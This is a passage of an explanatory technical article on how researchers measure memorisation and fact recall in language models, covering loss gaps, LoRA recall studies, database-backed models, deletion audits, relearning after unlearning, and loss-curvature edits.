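|---|---|---|---|---|
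| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 6.91 | Wrong in both models |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.18 | Changes from wrong to right |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.10 | Right in both models |

In the first row, exposure made the right answer 1,000 times as probable, but the model still gives a wrong one. In the second row, a gap of only 0.18 nats is enough to change the top answer if the comparison model gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.39.

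The large gap in the first row can still matter, because many systems sample their answers, picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Someone who asks the exposed model 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the right answer at least once, compared with 0.1% for the comparison model. They would still need a way to recognise it among the wrong ones. A study of recall should therefore report the gap, the probability the exposed model gives the right answer, and whether any other answer is more probable.

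### One bad token in a long answer

Greedy decoding always picks a token with a probability above 0.5, because no other token can be more probable. This corresponds to a loss below 0.693 nats. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, point out that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. Greedy decoding also picks a token with a probability of 0.2 if every other token is less probable.

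For a value with several tokens, the summed loss gives a similar guarantee. If the sum is below 0.693 nats, the product of the token probabilities is above 0.5, so each probability is too, and greedy decoding produces the whole name. Greedy decoding can also produce the whole name when the sum is higher. For example, five tokens with a probability of 0.6 each have a summed loss of 2.55 nats, and greedy decoding still gets all of them right.

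A low average loss does not guarantee that a model can reproduce a passage. Suppose a model gives 99 tokens of a 100-token passage a probability of 0.999 each, but gives the second token only 0.01. The average loss is 0.05 nats, yet greedy decoding will almost certainly go wrong at the second token. When researchers measure the loss, they give the model the correct second token before it predicts the third. When the model generates the passage, the wrong token becomes part of the context, and everything after it may be wrong too.

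Xu and colleagues observed this in practice. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The models had to reproduce long passages, some with part or all of their tokens replaced by random ones, or give the phone number that belonged to a name. The fall in loss followed a smooth formula:

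fall in loss = C × r^α × ℓ^(−β) + b

Here r is the LoRA rank, which sets the number of added parameters, ℓ is the length of the text, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. A low loss didn't always mean high accuracy. In many runs on the long passages, Qwen's average loss was close to zero, but it reproduced almost none of the tokens correctly.

A few "stubborn" tokens, whose probability stayed below 0.5 even in models with more parameters, caused most of the recall errors. In the runs on random text, a single position accounted for 28% of all first errors. The position of the earliest stubborn token also closely predicted the position of the first error (rank correlation 0.908).

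The researchers then concentrated the training on tokens below the threshold. With the largest number of added parameters, one version of this method raised Llama's exact recall of phone numbers from 59.3% to 100%. But on long passages, the same version did worse than ordinary training at the larger sizes.

The paper calls the threshold a "deterministic phase transition" of memory. That name is a little misleading, because the threshold comes from the rule for choosing tokens, and the parameters don't have to change abruptly when a probability passes 0.5. The problem is also smaller for a birthplace than for a long passage, because with "Kecskemét" the exposed model's probability for the first token largely determines whether it can name the town.

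### Switching off the database

Researchers can test recall directly in LMLMs, the models that look facts up in a database, by switching off the database. The model then has to produce answers from its parameters.

Zhao and colleagues did this with T-REx, a set of 11,615 short statements that end in a missing fact. Feldman and colleagues ran a similar test on their later version, Co-LMLM, and added the question sets PopQA, which focuses on less well-known subjects, and TriviaQA. Both groups also used FactScore, which checks what share of the facts in a generated biography a reference source supports. These are the results in percent for the largest model in each study, trained on Wikipedia:

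| Study and test | Standard model | Masked model, no database | Masked model with database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, T-REx | 52.0 | 38.5 | 58.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, FactScore | 14.0 | 12.8 | 31.9 |
| Feldman and colleagues, T-REx | 46.3 | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| Feldman and colleagues, PopQA | 16.2 | 13.5 | 46.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues, TriviaQA | 7.5 | 6.0 | 31.4 |
| Feldman and colleagues, FactScore | 10.0 | 18.7 | 34.2 |

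Both papers emphasise the drop when the masked model's database is turned off, which is 19.6 points in the first row. This drop measures how much the model relies on its database. The closest equivalent of a loss gap is the difference between the standard model and the masked model without its database, which is 13.5 points. On PopQA the drop is 33.0 points and the difference is 2.7 points, so the drop would be a very poor measure of memorisation there.

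The masked model could have scored 38.5% without storing 38.5% of the facts. Some T-REx statements are easy to guess, such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", where the expected answer is "actor". The scoring is also lenient, since an answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the first five content words. When Zhao and colleagues counted only the first word, the masked model with its database on beat the standard model by 0.1 points instead of 6.1. The masked model may have learned other answers from mentions that the annotation missed.

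On T-REx, the standard model scored 8.5 to 13.5 points higher than the masked model without its database at all four sizes that Zhao and colleagues tested. This is good evidence that training on the values helps a model recall them. The FactScore results are harder to interpret. Without a database, the masked model beat the standard one at two of those four sizes and in all three comparisons by Feldman and colleagues. A model can raise its FactScore by making safer statements, which is a likelier explanation than masking having taught the models more facts.

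The small difference on PopQA probably arises because the standard model had memorised few of the answers either. A test can only show that a model memorised less if an ordinary model would have memorised the answers. When Feldman and colleagues trained on 90 billion tokens of web text instead, the standard model's TriviaQA score rose from 7.5% to 18.6%, and its lead over the masked model without a database grew from 1.5 to 9.4 points.

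### The deletion audit

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested the released LMLM with 382 million parameters, one fact at a time. They asked for each fact under three conditions:

| Condition | Fact in database | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | Yes | On |
| DEL-ON | Deleted, including under other names | On |
| DEL-OFF | Deleted, including under other names | Off |

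A correct answer under DEL-OFF counts as parametric leakage, meaning that the model must have produced it from its parameters. The leakage rate was 0.11% across 12,228 tests. But a model of the same design and size had answered 38.5% of the T-REx statements without a database, so the difference between the tests needs explaining.

One reason is that the audit required the whole answer to match the stored value, apart from small differences in form, so a correct name followed by other words could count as wrong. The detailed results suggest that this affected the scores. For one set of facts about countries, prompts of the form "Tell me about X. X is" produced no exact matches without retrieval, but on average 18% of the words in the right answer appeared in the output. Some of these overlaps may be chance, since the outputs contained many other words.

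The prompts may also have made the model less likely to answer. Throughout the audit, Raeesi and Roed raised the probability of the markers that start and structure a lookup. According to their error analysis, retrieval returned "unknown" when it was off. If the model wrote a query and received "unknown" where the answer normally appears, it may have copied that word instead of using anything it had stored. Feldman and colleagues instead blocked the markers, so their model had to continue in plain text.

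The number of tests also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 12,228 tests used six prompts for each of 2,038 database entries, and about 14 of the answers were correct. Only 100 of the entries came from the released LMLM database. The model recalled none of these, which is compatible with a true recall rate of up to about 3%. The other entries came from 12 small databases that the researchers built about countries, politicians and sports. For three of these databases, which account for 24% of the tests, the model's answers were almost all wrong even with the database intact, so its failure to answer those questions after a deletion is no evidence that the parameters lack the facts.

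Raeesi and Roed conclude that the model behaves much like one that never saw the facts. They tested neither such a model nor an ordinary model trained on the same text. If the ordinary model also scored close to zero on these strict prompts, the audit would provide little evidence about masking.

The audit is more informative about deletion. With retrieval on, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of the tests on the released database, and in 13.6% on databases with added near-duplicates. For example, after the researchers deleted Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the model could still find it as the seat of the "Government of United States". Deleting one entry doesn't remove others that give the same information, as with reworded statements in training text.

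### Traces too weak to produce an answer

A model that answers no questions without retrieval may still have learned something about the facts. Suppose three models give "Kecskemét" these probabilities, treating it as one token:

| Training | Probability | Loss (nats) | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the birthplace | 0.001 | 6.91 | None |
| Saw it, but with the loss masked | 0.004 | 5.52 | None |
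| Ordinary training | 0.6 | 0.51 | Correct |

The masked model's loss is 1.39 nats lower than that of the model that never saw the birthplace, but both would score zero on a test that counts exact answers. Loss can also be misleadingly high, for example when a model has learned to avoid a word or to output a lookup marker instead.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to tell absent knowledge from suppressed knowledge. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and compared several ways of removing biology. One filter left out the biology articles, and a stricter one also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their own method, selective gradient masking, let biology articles update only a small set of reserved parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training. They also tested RMU, which further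 trains a finished model to unlearn a subject.

Before measuring the losses, they trained a correction to each model's output scores so that a model wouldn't seem to lack knowledge merely because it gave all biology words very low probabilities. They then looked at the losses on individual tokens, since a few extreme values can produce a high average. With selective gradient masking, losses had risen moderately on many biology tokens rather than enormously on a few.

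The token losses showed widespread damage, which suppression can also cause. For a more direct test, the researchers taught the models biology again by fine-tuning each one on an equal mixture of biology and other text. They counted the steps until each model's loss on biology matched that of a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| How biology was removed | Steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
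|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out related subjects as well | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The model treated with RMU recovered in a seventh of the time the strictly filtered model needed, which is strong evidence that it still had most of its knowledge of biology. Selective gradient masking had made the model slightly worse at general text, which could itself have slowed recovery. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, when their loss on general text matched the masked model's. The masked model took about as long to recover as the one trained without biology articles, but its loss fell faster at first. They infer that their method had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

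Excluding a value from the loss is a different method from masking gradients, so these results don't directly describe LMLMs. Rathi and Radford ran a similar test that is closer to LMLMs. In that test, the model trained with masked medical tokens relearned medicine faster than the one that had never received those tokens as input.

Relearning needs a different design for a single fact, because almost any model will learn Odile Marrenbach's birthplace within a few steps if researchers fine-tune it on a sentence that states it. They could instead invent 200 people, give them random birthplaces, and train one model with the towns masked and another with the towns replaced by placeholders. They would then fine-tune both models on the birthplaces of 100 people and measure the loss on the other 100. If the loss fell to 5.2 nats in the masked model and stayed at 6.6 in the other, fine-tuning would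 have brought out traces of the birthplaces that lower the loss by 1.4 nats per fact. Both models would have had the same practice at stating birthplaces, so practice alone couldn't explain the difference.

### Memorisation and the curvature of the loss

In a closed-book test, the exposed model and the comparison model receive the same prompt and differ only in their parameters. A reliable gap therefore shows that exposure left some information in the parameters, but not which parameters store it or whether they store it separately from other knowledge.

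Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for signs of memorisation in the parameters themselves. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move in a given direction. A single memorised passage has high curvature in some directions, because small changes in those directions destroy the memory. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary by Goodfire, where the researchers work, explains that these directions have low curvature when averaged over many texts, because a direction that serves one passage hardly affects the others. Directions that matter for many texts, such as those involved in grammar or reasoning, have higher average curvature.

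The researchers estimated the average curvature of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from about 20 million tokens of text. Each direction in a layer's table of parameters pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its curvature is approximately a product:

curvature of a direction = strength of the input pattern × sensitivity of the loss to the output pattern

They ranked the directions by this product, kept those that made up the top 60% of the total, and removed the rest. They did this in three of the later layers, then compared the edited model's scores with the original's:

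| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to fact recall. The edited model could still answer from a supplied text but had become worse at answering from memory. Recalling facts therefore seems to depend more on narrowly used directions than reading facts from a text does. It depends on those directions much less than recitation does, which fits the distinction between memorising a passage and knowing what it states.

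Accuracy fell most on rare types of facts. It changed by only a few points for countries' largest cities, but fell by 78% relative to the original for companies' chief executives. The ranking of fact types by frequency is approximate, because the researchers took it from an earlier model trained on different text.

None of this shows where the model stores a particular fact, because the curvature is an average over many texts and the edit removes many directions at once. Goodfire itself warns that the method can be "heavy-handed". A model that can't give Marrenbach's birthplace after the edit may have lost the fact or only the ability to retrieve it. Merullo and colleagues also caution that low-curvature directions may be used for precise calculations rather than for storing memories, and that memorised text may return after further training.

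Applying the same edit to both models in a matched pair would connect this evidence to a single fact. Suppose the edit shrinks the gap on "Kecskemét" from 6.2 to 1.0 nats. If the exposed model's loss has risen while the comparison model's has barely changed, most of what the exposed model gained from the sentence depended on the directions the edit removed. If the comparison model's loss has fallen instead, the smaller gap gives little evidence about where the exposed model holds the fact.
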